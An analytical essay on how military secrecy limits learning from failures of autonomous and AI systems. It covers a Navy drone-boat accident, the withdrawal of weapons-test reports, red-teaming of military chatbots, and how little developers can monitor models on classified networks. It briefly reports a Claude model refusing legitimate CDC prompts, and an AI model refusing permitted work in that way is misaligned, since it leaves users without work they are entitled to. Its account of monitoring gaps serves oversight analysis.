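# Military secrecy and learning from the failures of autonomous systems

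## Military secrecy and how organisations learn from failure

Organisations that run dangerous machinery make it safer mostly by learning from failures. Someone reports a failure, an investigator works out the cause, and everyone who runs the same equipment gets the fix. Armed forces do this too, but their rules restrict who may read about a weapon's weaknesses. Those rules now cover autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that, once started, choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. An incident is an event in which such a system causes harm, or behaves outside its intended limits in a way that could have caused harm. An incident that causes no harm is called a near miss.

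Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* describes an accident on 23 June 2025, when the US Navy was preparing to test self-driving boats off Channel Islands Harbor in California. Support vessels were towing the boats out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and autonomy switched off, when one boat's autonomy mode came on. Its software was set to keep 80 metres away from every other object, so the boat drove away from the towboat it was still tied to. The towboat capsized, and its captain, who had no way to control the drone, went into the water. The drone then turned back towards him, and a second captain had to put his own vessel in between while a third pulled the man out. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on autonomy mode. The boats then got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display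 of their current mode.

That finding was useful to the dock operators and towboat captains at the next test, and to L3Harris, which made the software, and BlackSea Technologies, which built the boat. Anduril also had a direct interest, because its own software was on other boats of the same model that day. Less directly involved, but still with a use for the finding, were other drone boat makers, allied navies, the members of Congress who fund the programme, and civilian firms building ships without crews. Manson writes that rival companies would start sharing safety lessons, so at least some others in the programme apparently heard about it.

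Outsiders depended on leaks to learn about the accidents. The first report, DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, came about a week later and relied on unnamed sources. In August Reuters obtained videos of another accident, during a July test, in which one drone boat stalled and a second hit it and vaulted over its deck. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

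### From a failure to a lesson

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable. Someone must attribute it to an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who discloses it. A database must then capture the report, and the report must fall within the database's scope.

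The towboat accident was easy to detect because a man was in the sea, but its cause was harder to establish. Manson's account points to a slip by an operator, who L3Harris said did not work for the company. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different repairs, since a button would address the operator's slip but not a faulty link between two companies' programs.

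Incident databases also recorded the accidents erratically. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) carries the date of the Reuters story, and its machine-written summary attributes both accidents to malfunctions such as software glitches. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, opened *Incident 1561* (2026) a year and six days after the event, based on one press article. The entry's description mentions the inadvertent command but not the safety lock or the new button, so a boatbuilder who found it would learn very little about how to prevent a similar accident.

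Each filter acts only on the incidents that passed the previous one, so the pass rates multiply. The table shows what happens to 1,000 incidents under invented pass rates. In the first column, every filter passes 80% of the incidents that reach it. The second column is the same except that disclosure passes only 10%. The third keeps disclosure at 10% and also lowers attribution and recording to 60% each, as might happen if the people able to diagnose a fault could not see the evidence.

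| Incidents left after | Nothing secret | Outsiders shut out | Insiders hampered too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Attribution | 640 | 640 | 480 |
| Recording | 512 | 512 | 288 |
| Disclosure | 410 | 51 | 29 |
| Capture | 328 | 41 | 23 |
| Scope | 262 | 33 | 18 |

Even with nothing secret, nearly three quarters of the incidents are filtered out, though no single filter looks severe. Tightening one filter then cuts the public total by a factor of eight. The recording row matters more to the armed forces, because it counts the incidents they have on file. They hold as many records in the second column as in an open world, but almost half of those are missing in the third.

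Mengesha and colleagues expect real filters to pass acute, dramatic and unambiguous harms most often. The capsizing was all three, and it had more witnesses because the Navy had to call in the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol. When a program mislabels a truck in a secret video feed, there is no dramatic event for outsiders to see. The publicly known military failures are therefore probably a poor sample of all military failures. Their number is also a poor measure of risk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines the willingness to report, the amount of use and the rate of harm per use, and outsiders usually know none of the three for military systems.

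### Kinds of secrecy and whom they shut out

The best-known barrier is classification, the legal marking of information as confidential, secret or top secret. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the US rules. Officials choose the level according to whether they expect a leak to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The subjects they may classify include weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems, and an account of how an autonomous weapon fails fits both descriptions.

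A person who wants to read a classified account of a failure needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which is a determination that they require that specific information for an authorised government task. The first two conditions exclude the public, the press and most academic researchers. The need-to-know condition also excludes some people with clearances. An engineer on one drone programme has no general right to read about the failures of another, and she would struggle to show that she needs a report if she does not know it exists.

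Some of the order's provisions favour learning from failure. It forbids officials to classify information to hide error or prevent embarrassment, and it requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to those who qualify. It also treats the whole Department of Defense as one agency for passing information on, so sharing between the Army and the Navy does not count as sharing between agencies. Two other provisions hinder anyone compiling a record of failures. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they do not reveal separately, which could apply to a database of minor faults. And if officials cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the default term is ten years, extendable to 25, by which time the software may be long out of use.

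Information that is not classified can still be restricted as controlled unclassified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines this as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Holders may share it for a "lawful Government purpose", a broad test that can admit contractors and state or local agencies but excludes the press, independent researchers and companies with no government business. If a test accident involves no secret technology, this marking may well determine who can see the records.

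Some barriers are designed to keep information from other insiders. A compartment is a subdivision of secret information open only to people approved for that subject, whatever their general clearance. A special access programme has stricter rules than its classification level alone would require. Under the Obama administration's order, officials may create one only when the normal rules cannot meet an exceptional threat or vulnerability, and must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may admit only the director of the office that oversees classification across the government, and none of the office's other staff. These restrictions also exclude some people with top secret clearances who may be working on the same kind of machine.

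People who are reluctant to admit a failure can keep it private without classifying it. A press office can decline to comment, a contractor can stay quiet to protect its next sale, and an officer can leave an awkward sentence out of a report. Two other legal doctrines also help to keep failures private. The safety privilege shields parts of military accident investigations, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a court.

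Internal reports can still be blunt despite this reluctance. Shelby Holliday and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, saw a routine Navy follow-up report on another drone-boat exercise, which used Anduril's software. In it, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The newspaper noted that such comments were unusual for a report of that type. Publicly, the Navy said that the exercise had been handled safely.

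### The double black box

Modern AI adds a difficulty that secrecy did not create. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, starts from the fact that users and even programmers often cannot follow how a model reached its output. Put such a model inside an institution that hides its own decisions and there are two boxes, one within the other. Overseers cannot see into the institution, and the officials inside it cannot fully see into the model. In terms of the funnel, the outer box blocks disclosure and the inner one blocks attribution. The inner box stays shut even for an investigator with every clearance there is. (The towboat accident had only the outer box: a mis-sent message is the kind of cause that ordinary investigation can find.)

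In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) writes that members of Congress may not know what makes an AI weapon fail or what part autonomy played in civilian deaths, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel also doubts some of the remedies. Deeks hopes that technology companies might check the government, but Patel replies that the same companies are pressing for faster adoption and warning against regulation. Patel does think secrecy can be reduced. Congress has made the government review secret surveillance-court opinions for release, and the public learned a good deal from the redacted versions.

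Deeks is mainly concerned with whether the government acts lawfully and can justify what it does, rather than whether engineers repair a faulty sensor. But she also argues that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink among officials, and that outsiders with other perspectives help to correct these habits. If she is right, excluding outsiders also makes insiders worse at finding their own mistakes, including technical ones. This is plausible, but the essay supports it only with a general appeal to history and human psychology, and gives no example of a missed technical fault.

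### Feedback that military AI lacks

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) raises a similar worry, based on incentives. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, responds to the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and mistakes have serious consequences. He argues that in civilian life, people are held to account for their errors. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a citation, rejected applicants sue over a discriminatory hiring tool, and doctors hold back from new tools for fear of liability.

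Organisations that build and use military AI are shielded from many of the consequences of its failures. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and in 2025 the Pentagon could sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies, knowing that some of the money might be wasted. When a strike hits the wrong target, the people harmed are civilians on the battlefield. Classification and the state secrets privilege keep evidence from courts and researchers. Under its AI strategy, the Pentagon is also meant to treat slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

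The most serious obstacle Sullivan identifies to learning inside the armed forces is that they often lack what he calls ground truth. After a strike, the attacker often cannot establish who was there. Analysts tend to see what they expected to see, and institutions reward them for calling the decision correct. He cites military research that found misidentification behind about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012. An error that nobody recognises is lost before any classification officer handles the report. More openness might help by letting in journalists or aid groups who know who died, but declassifying the strike report would not be enough, because the report would be wrong.

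The argument is weaker where failures hurt the force that owns the system. Military AI may lack feedback from markets and courts, but it does get feedback from users, at least when they are the ones who suffer. Soldiers have good reason to complain about a drone that does not work, and the Navy's programme added its new button after a captain ended up in the water. Sullivan presents Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" scheme, which lets foreign arms companies try their products at the front, as a way of pushing risk onto Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. But the scheme also gives the companies performance data and user feedback almost at once, faster than a peacetime test range would.

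### Two versions of the claim

The claim that secrecy prevents learning has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that outsiders, such as other companies, allied governments, researchers, legislators and the public, cannot learn from military failures. This is close to the purpose of the secrecy rules, and the open questions are how much information leaks out anyway and how much the missing knowledge would have improved safety. The second column of the table gives figures for the weak form.

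The strong form of the claim is that the military itself cannot learn, so the same fault persists from one deployment to the next. This does not follow from the weak form, because an air force could hide every crash from the public and still fix the faults that caused them. For the strong form to be true, secrecy must impede learning within the military by keeping evidence from the people who could diagnose a fault, keeping a known fix from another programme that needs it, or removing the outside pressure without which nobody investigates.

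The drone boat case counts somewhat against the claim that secrecy stops organisations learning from failure, since investigators found a cause within the programme and the rivals began to talk. The case is not conclusive, because a second accident followed within weeks and Reuters's source gave the same broad explanation for both. Nor would a repeated failure by itself show that secrecy was to blame, since organisations with no secrets also repeat mistakes through haste, thrift or not reading the report. Stronger evidence would be a case in which somebody had recorded the fault, the people running the next system could have used the record, and a secrecy rule or a habit of concealment kept it from them.

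## Independent testing and outside red-teaming of military AI

Testing lets armed forces find faults in a weapon before anyone depends on it. They are also more likely to learn from a fault found in a test than from one found in combat, because testers look for faults and have to record what they see. Secrecy limits who may take part in the tests and who may read the results.

### How the United States tests a weapon

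The company developing a weapon tests it first. Its engineers check the weapon against the contract, usually alongside engineers from the government office buying it, and that office gets the results. Operational testing comes later, when the armed service that ordered the weapon tries it in realistic conditions with the kind of troops who will use it. The services have their own agencies for this, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, points out in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that these testers "ultimately answer to the service", and the service's leaders usually want the weapon in the field quickly.

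Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because troops in Vietnam had gone into combat with M16 rifles that jammed. The president appoints the Director, who is a civilian. Under title 10, section 139 of the U.S. Code, the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can give opinions directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The services must promptly send the Director the results of all their operational tests. The Director may also send observers to tests and see any Defense Department record the job requires.

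The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* sets the strictest rules, which apply to major programmes. Operational testing cannot begin until the Director approves the plan in writing. The maker's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs they would also do when the weapon is in combat, and the maker may not help set the criteria for judging it. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not decide on full production until the defence committees in Congress have that report, exactly as the Secretary received it.

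| Document | Author | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a service's operational tests | The service | The Director |
| Safety concerns from testing a major programme | The Director | That programme's manager |
| Report on a major programme | The Director | The Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries, the defence committees in Congress |
| Annual report on all operational testing | The Director | The Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries, the heads of the services, Congress |

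As CNN noted in a story that KTVZ carried, the office has no power to shut anything down, even when a weapon tests poorly. It can only make sure that the people who approve the purchase know what the tests found.

The law requires the Director to report a safety concern to the manager of the programme concerned but does not mention managers of similar programmes, a gap that matters for learning across programmes. Of the documents in the table, only the annual report is meant to inform all the services about faults in many weapons.

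This procedure fits AI systems poorly. The main checkpoint comes when a programme moves from a small first batch to full production. Software has no equivalent stage because extra copies cost almost nothing, and the maker may replace the model a month after the test. The Director has a right to see records "in the Department of Defense", which does not clearly cover a company's internal tests of a commercial model. Many newer projects also follow a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, the Director's office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and its staff told congressional auditors that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

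### Which results must be unclassified

Section 139 requires an unrestricted version only of the annual report. The Director may send Congress a version that is classified or marked as controlled unclassified information, but must then also send one that is unclassified and "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The section on major programmes has no matching rule for the individual reports.

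In December 2021 the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced a controlled version of the annual report for Congress, to keep test details out of adversaries' hands. According to Marine Corps Times' *Censoring weapons tests risks troops' lives, says Warren* (2022), the public version left out information on more than 20 programmes, including the Marines' troubled CH-53K helicopter. The law at the time required an unclassified version but did not mention controls on unclassified information. After a dispute, Congress tightened the wording in December 2022 to cover such controls.

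Section 139 still guarantees the unrestricted version only to Congress and does not mention a website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, points to a second statute that requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. If that statute applies here, and its wording seems to fit, the Pentagon must post this report too.

### The withdrawal of July 2026

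On 30 July 2026 the Director's office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Director, Amy Henninger, gave the order. The office moved the collection to a restricted network that requires a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to some military, government and contractor personnel after an FBI background check. The stated reason for the move was that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

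The Pentagon had done something similar before. A spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity that the department had stopped posting the reports online after 2001, although reporters and the public could still get a printed copy. POGO's *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010* records that the office later reversed that decision and posted the missing years.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, objected to the removal of the reports in a letter of 12 August to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They quote section 139, call for the return of every report, and ask what analysis the decision was based on. They suspect the Pentagon of trying to keep the public from judging whether expensive weapons work.

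POGO posted its own copies on a page titled *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* (DOT&E is the Director's office). It also found that the office had removed the links but left many of the files in place. On 17 August, anyone who knew the address of one of those files, or found it through a search engine, could still open it on the Pentagon's site.

Outsiders lost another source in the same month. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, writes a yearly report on the F-35 fighter. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declared the entire latest report controlled unclassified information, so GAO could not publish it. According to GAO, this had not happened in two decades of F-35 reports. Babel says GAO's annual assessments and the Director's reports had been the main open sources on major weapons programmes.

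### Can AI turn harmless facts into a secret?

The Pentagon's reason is a version of an old argument about aggregation. Suppose one report mentions that a radar performs poorly in heavy rain, another that a certain missile depends on that radar, and a budget document that the radar's replacement is three years late. Each fact is worth little alone, but an enemy could combine them to choose when to attack. US classification rules already apply this principle to collections of unclassified items. The new claim is that combining the pieces, which used to take skilled analysts a long time, is now much faster because a language model can read 25 years of reports in an afternoon. So a report that was safe to publish in 2010 may not be safe today.

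This argument is reasonable in principle. The Federation of American Scientists, which is critical of how the Pentagon is adopting AI, also thinks AI makes it easier to draw inferences from scattered datasets, though it is concerned about profiles of people rather than of weapons. But the argument is hard to apply to these reports.

The old reports were on a public website for years, so any foreign intelligence service that wanted them presumably has copies. Removing them now mostly inconveniences people who did not save them. The argument applies much better to future reports, but when Responsible Statecraft asked about those, a Pentagon official did not clarify whether they would appear only on the restricted network.

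Babel describes the reports as covering how weapons performed and where their maintenance fell short. A restricted version, which O'Toole's policy kept from the public until POGO obtained and released it, gives some idea of what officials considered too sensitive to print. Inside Defense picked out its finding that F-35s were available only 61% of the time on average. That figure could give an enemy planner some idea of how many aircraft could fly in the first days of a war, but it does not help anyone shoot one down, and it is at least as useful to a legislator deciding whether to buy more. In *Coalition to Pentagon*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition of campaign groups similarly argued that information is not sensitive merely because it casts doubt on a weapon.

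An old report helps an attacker only if the weaknesses it describes are still there. If a report from 2012 would help someone defeat a weapon in 2026, the weapon has had the same weakness for fourteen years. Sometimes that is unavoidable because of physics or the weapon's basic design. In other cases, public embarrassment might have been the quickest way to get the fault fixed, and keeping the report secret removes that pressure.

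An AI program that can compile a weapon's weaknesses for an enemy can also help the weapon's owners by searching the same reports for faults that recur from one weapon to the next. Cardholders can still search the reports this way, but legislators' advisers, academics and companies without a card have to rely on copies of them.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by experiment. It could give cleared analysts a capable model and all the public reports, and have them check whether the resulting profiles contain anything the rules would class as secret. If they did, the aggregation argument would be right, but the analysts would also know which passages to cut, so withdrawing every page for 25 years would still be hard to justify.

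### Who lost access

Congress has used the Pentagon's weapons testing reports to decide which programmes to fund, and the reports gave voters some insight into those decisions, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Congress is still entitled to the annual report and the reports on major programmes, and military engineers and contractors' staff with access cards can read the collection on the restricted network. Those without access are mainly reporters, researchers, watchdog groups and companies that do not yet have defence contracts. A civilian shipyard building a crewless vessel would also lack access.

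This supports the weaker claim about secrecy, that outsiders cannot learn from military failures. The withdrawal is little evidence that the armed forces cannot learn from them, because most of the people who could repair a weapon kept their access.

It is harder to judge how much the outsiders lost. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the recent reports had already lost most of their value. In his view, readers could tell good weapons from bad ones in the reports from the Bush and Obama years, but mostly cannot in the recent ones. If he is right, the older reports in the collection are the most informative, but the weapons they describe have also changed the most since.

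### Fewer people to find the faults

The cuts to the Director's office are a more serious problem for learning inside the armed forces. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions he called redundant and shrink its staff. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports that the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross put the reduction at about 74% of the staff and almost 80% of the budget.

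Sources differ on the size of the office's civilian staff before the order. Warren and Norcross give 126 authorised posts, a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89, and Air Force Times reported 82 civilians actually at work. All three agree that the order left 30. GAO's table shows a partial recovery to 45 posts in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025.

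The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes each, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the Pentagon had stopped the work of the contractor that managed it. The office lost secure workspace too, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Secrecy can obstruct insiders in this way without anyone deciding to keep them out, since an officer with every required clearance may still be unable to read a secret test report if there is no approved room to read it in.

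The officers told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Such faults drop out at the recording stage of the funnel from failure to public database, so later declassification cannot reveal them. The officers' warning may partly reflect self-interest, because the cuts were to their own office, and they described a risk rather than a known case. But the risk is plausible, because fewer people are checking and some of them do not understand what they are checking.

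Congress pushed back in December 2025 with amendments, included in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, that require the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. The same act bars the Secretary from reducing seven testing programmes before the end of September 2027 unless he first sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. It also orders the Director to include the Joint Fires Network and two other projects in the annual report, and to use an alternative test procedure for any part of them that the Pentagon buys as software. That procedure could become a better fit for AI than a checkpoint designed for production lines.

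### What an outside red team needs

Operational testers mostly check whether a system does its job, while red-teamers try to make it fail or misbehave to find its faults before others do. Outsiders are useful for red-teaming because they do not share the developers' assumptions and have less reason to be lenient. To do the work properly, they need access to the model, realistic test data, and permission to publish what they find.

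Classification affects these needs to different degrees. Outside testers can sometimes get access to the model, because some military tools are built on commercial language models that anyone can use. But the commercial version may not behave like the military one. *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) describes a proposal to train copies of such models on classified data. The Pentagon would be the data's sole owner, and someone from the AI company would have access only in rare cases. An outside team that tested the public model might then find faults that both versions share, such as a tendency to invent details in a summary, but it would miss anything that the classified training introduced.

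Realistic data is hard to get. A red team for a targeting program would want the actual sensor feeds, the list of target types and the alert thresholds, all of which are likely to be secret. The team could make up substitutes, but many faults in image recognition depend on small details of the real images, such as haze, camera angle or compression, which invented data may not reproduce.

Clearances can solve both of these problems for a small group of outsiders, but the group still cannot publish its findings. A cleared team can report flaws to the programme office, which can then fix them. However, the team cannot tell the makers of similar systems, and other researchers cannot check its work or point out an attack it missed. The public also cannot know whether the office acted on the findings.

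### The medical chatbot exercise

The Pentagon has opened some AI testing to more people. In autumn 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a red-teaming pilot through Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. Participants tested language models for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and serving as a medical advice chatbot. An earlier exercise that spring had offered a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

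The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) describes a test in which more than 200 people compared three models, identified only as among the most popular. They produced over 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities. That number doesn't show how often a doctor would run into a problem, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations it took to produce the findings, how many of them described the same fault, or how the three models compared.

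Defense One (2025) reports that the clinicians and healthcare analysts in what the Pentagon called a crowdsourced exercise came from within the department. The Defense Health Agency says they came from its own ranks, the military's medical university and the services. The organisation running the exercise was from outside. The participants were independent by profession, since a nurse has no particular stake in which model an AI office chooses.

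The Pentagon could open up this subject partly because the models were already popular products. Military medicine also resembles civilian medicine, so the organisers could use invented patients without losing much realism. The findings were safe to discuss too, because an enemy gains nothing on the battlefield by learning that a chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men.

A targeting tool fails on nearly all of these points. The test cases would show what the military looks for and how well its sensors see. The findings could also help the enemy. If testers discovered that a certain pattern of paint made the program read a tank as a bus, an opposing army could paint its tanks that way. This is a good reason for secrecy, at least until the developers fix the fault. The case for secrecy is weaker when a fault has nothing to do with targets. A model that drops the word "not" when it summarises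 a clinical note may do the same with an intelligence report, and the Pentagon could look for that fault by giving invented notes to a large group of testers without security clearances.

### Government testing of frontier models

Governments also test the most capable commercial models before release, which can catch faults before the military adapts them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this testing. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give government scientists new models before public release to check for security flaws. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News, reports that the department then removed the details from its website. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and publishes some of its results.

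Government testers with security clearances can check some model outputs that ordinary outside researchers cannot. If a model describes how to build part of a weapon, an uncleared tester may be unable to tell whether the description is right, because the correct answer is secret. When cleared testers report a flaw to the developer, the fix can reach every customer of that model, including the armed forces, even if the public never hears about it. This is better for learning than a secret report that stops at one programme office.

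A test before public release covers only the commercial model, not a copy that the Pentagon later trains on its own data, connects to its own sensors and runs on a classified network, where even the maker may have trouble seeing what happens. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that the public lacks even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe and effective they are. The Federation of American Scientists says that AI companies do not yet have mature methods for testing their models in high-stakes national security work.

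The federation's memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon go beyond vendor-led trials, red-team its AI systems before deployment and keep a central store of benchmarks. The store could be useful even if it stayed entirely secret, as long as programmes could share it. A team testing a new system could then run the tests that an earlier system had failed.

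## What can be observed once AI runs on a classified network

Testing before delivery misses some faults that appear only when people use the system for real work. The maker of a commercial AI model can often find these faults because it runs the service and can watch how the model behaves. On a classified network, the maker may have almost no developer visibility, which is the ability to see how a model is used and how it behaves after delivery.

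A lawsuit has produced unusually detailed public information about what can be observed once AI runs on a classified network. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop either limit. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic sued, and the case depended partly on how much a company can see and control after it hands over a model.

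### Commercial Claude and Claude Gov

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three safeguards on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Monitoring software looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a policy on how they may use the model.

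Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a separate version of Claude called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software records a risk score for users' prompts but cannot intervene or change the model's behavior. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. The company supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and responds to any feedback and requests it receives. It cannot alter or shut down a model in service, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

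Most of these details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business. The company had a reason to emphasise how little access it had, since the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much. But the government offered no evidence against his description, and it eventually stopped basing its case on the claim that Anthropic had live access.

The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects. Anthropic still could not see how people used Claude Gov because of the way the Pentagon and its contractors had installed the model.

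This splits the knowledge needed to fix a fault. The Pentagon and its contractors have the prompts and the answers, while Anthropic knows how it trained the model and can train another. If an analyst notices that Claude Gov keeps confusing two towns with similar names, the Pentagon can run similar prompts to see how often it happens, because a deployed model does not change. The Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's help to find out why. A law requiring developers to report incidents would not solve this, because Anthropic cannot see incidents on the classified network.

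Fixing faults is also slow. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the replacement before anyone uses it. Users may be able to work around a fault by rewording their prompts, but the fault remains until the new model arrives.

A case at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows how a developer can respond when it learns of a failure. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and its business partners to make the model usable for the CDC. But refusals are easy to report because users notice them immediately. If the model had given wrong answers that read well, the agency might not have noticed, and Anthropic would then probably not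 have heard about them.

### How much positive feedback proves

Ramasamy also declared that, apart from the dispute over terms, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. The statement helped the company in court, but it is weak evidence that Claude Gov was reliable. The model may have worked well, or it may have made mistakes that users did not notice, reported only to their own office, or considered too secret to describe to a supplier.

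The less often complaints reach a developer, the less it can infer from hearing none. As an invented example, suppose that a good model makes two serious errors a year and a bad one makes 20, and that each error has the same chance of reaching the developer, independently of the others.

| Chance that each error reaches the developer | Chance of no complaints about the good model | Chance of no complaints about the bad model |
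|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 12% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% |

A developer who starts by thinking the two models are equally likely, and then hears no complaints for a year, should be 87% confident of having the good model in the first case. In the second case the developer should be only 55% confident, so a year without complaints is very weak evidence that the model is the good one.

Praise is somewhat better evidence than silence, because it shows that some users were satisfied. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". But a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer, and praise for a model's usual performance reveals little about rare errors.

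The government's behaviour in court may be better evidence. Its lawyers wanted to show that Claude was a risk, so they had a reason to bring up any bad failure they knew about, and the incident they kept returning to was the CDC's. This suggests that they knew of no worse one they were willing to reveal. But they may have kept classified failures out of a public case, and they would not have known about any problems that users never reported.

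### What OpenAI's terms allow

On 27 February, the day Hegseth ordered the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud. OpenAI runs its own safety software there, including classifiers, programs that sort material into categories such as permitted and forbidden. It can also update the classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

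| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity | Software records risk scores | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
| Can the developer read the results? | Yes, at least for some harmful activity | No | Yes, but OpenAI does not say how fully |
| Can the software intervene? | Sometimes | No | OpenAI does not say |
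| Developer's role after delivery | Runs the service | Responds to feedback and requests | Cleared staff work with the users |

OpenAI could learn a good deal this way. Its staff might notice that the model often refuses legitimate requests or loses track of its instructions during long tasks. If a prompt includes the documents the model is summarising, a cleared researcher could check whether the summary invents anything. OpenAI writes that its researchers will help improve the systems over time, which would be hard without information about faults. But it does not say how much of the traffic they see, or what they may tell colleagues without clearances who work on the next public model.

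The classifiers have a narrower purpose. OpenAI presents them as a way to verify that the Pentagon respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Many serious mistakes would not break these limits. If a model summarises a report and describes a hospital as a barracks, its user has done nothing forbidden, so a classifier built to detect forbidden uses may not flag the mistake. OpenAI could build other classifiers to detect errors, but they would have to do so from the text alone. The staff might also not find out what a commander did with an answer after it left the system.

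The terms do not cover AI that runs on board a weapon. OpenAI will not put its models on edge devices, such as the computer inside a drone, and gives this as one reason the Pentagon could not use them to power fully autonomous weapons. Monitoring such a weapon would be harder than monitoring a cloud service. A drone may have no connection to its maker, especially if the enemy is jamming its signals, and its records may be lost if it crashes behind enemy lines.

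On 2 March, OpenAI published additional contract language about domestic surveillance and announced that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a new agreement. It also described a working group that the Pentagon planned to set up with the leading AI companies, the cloud companies and its own staff. Members could use the group to compare faults, but the subjects OpenAI listed were emerging capabilities, privacy and national security challenges.

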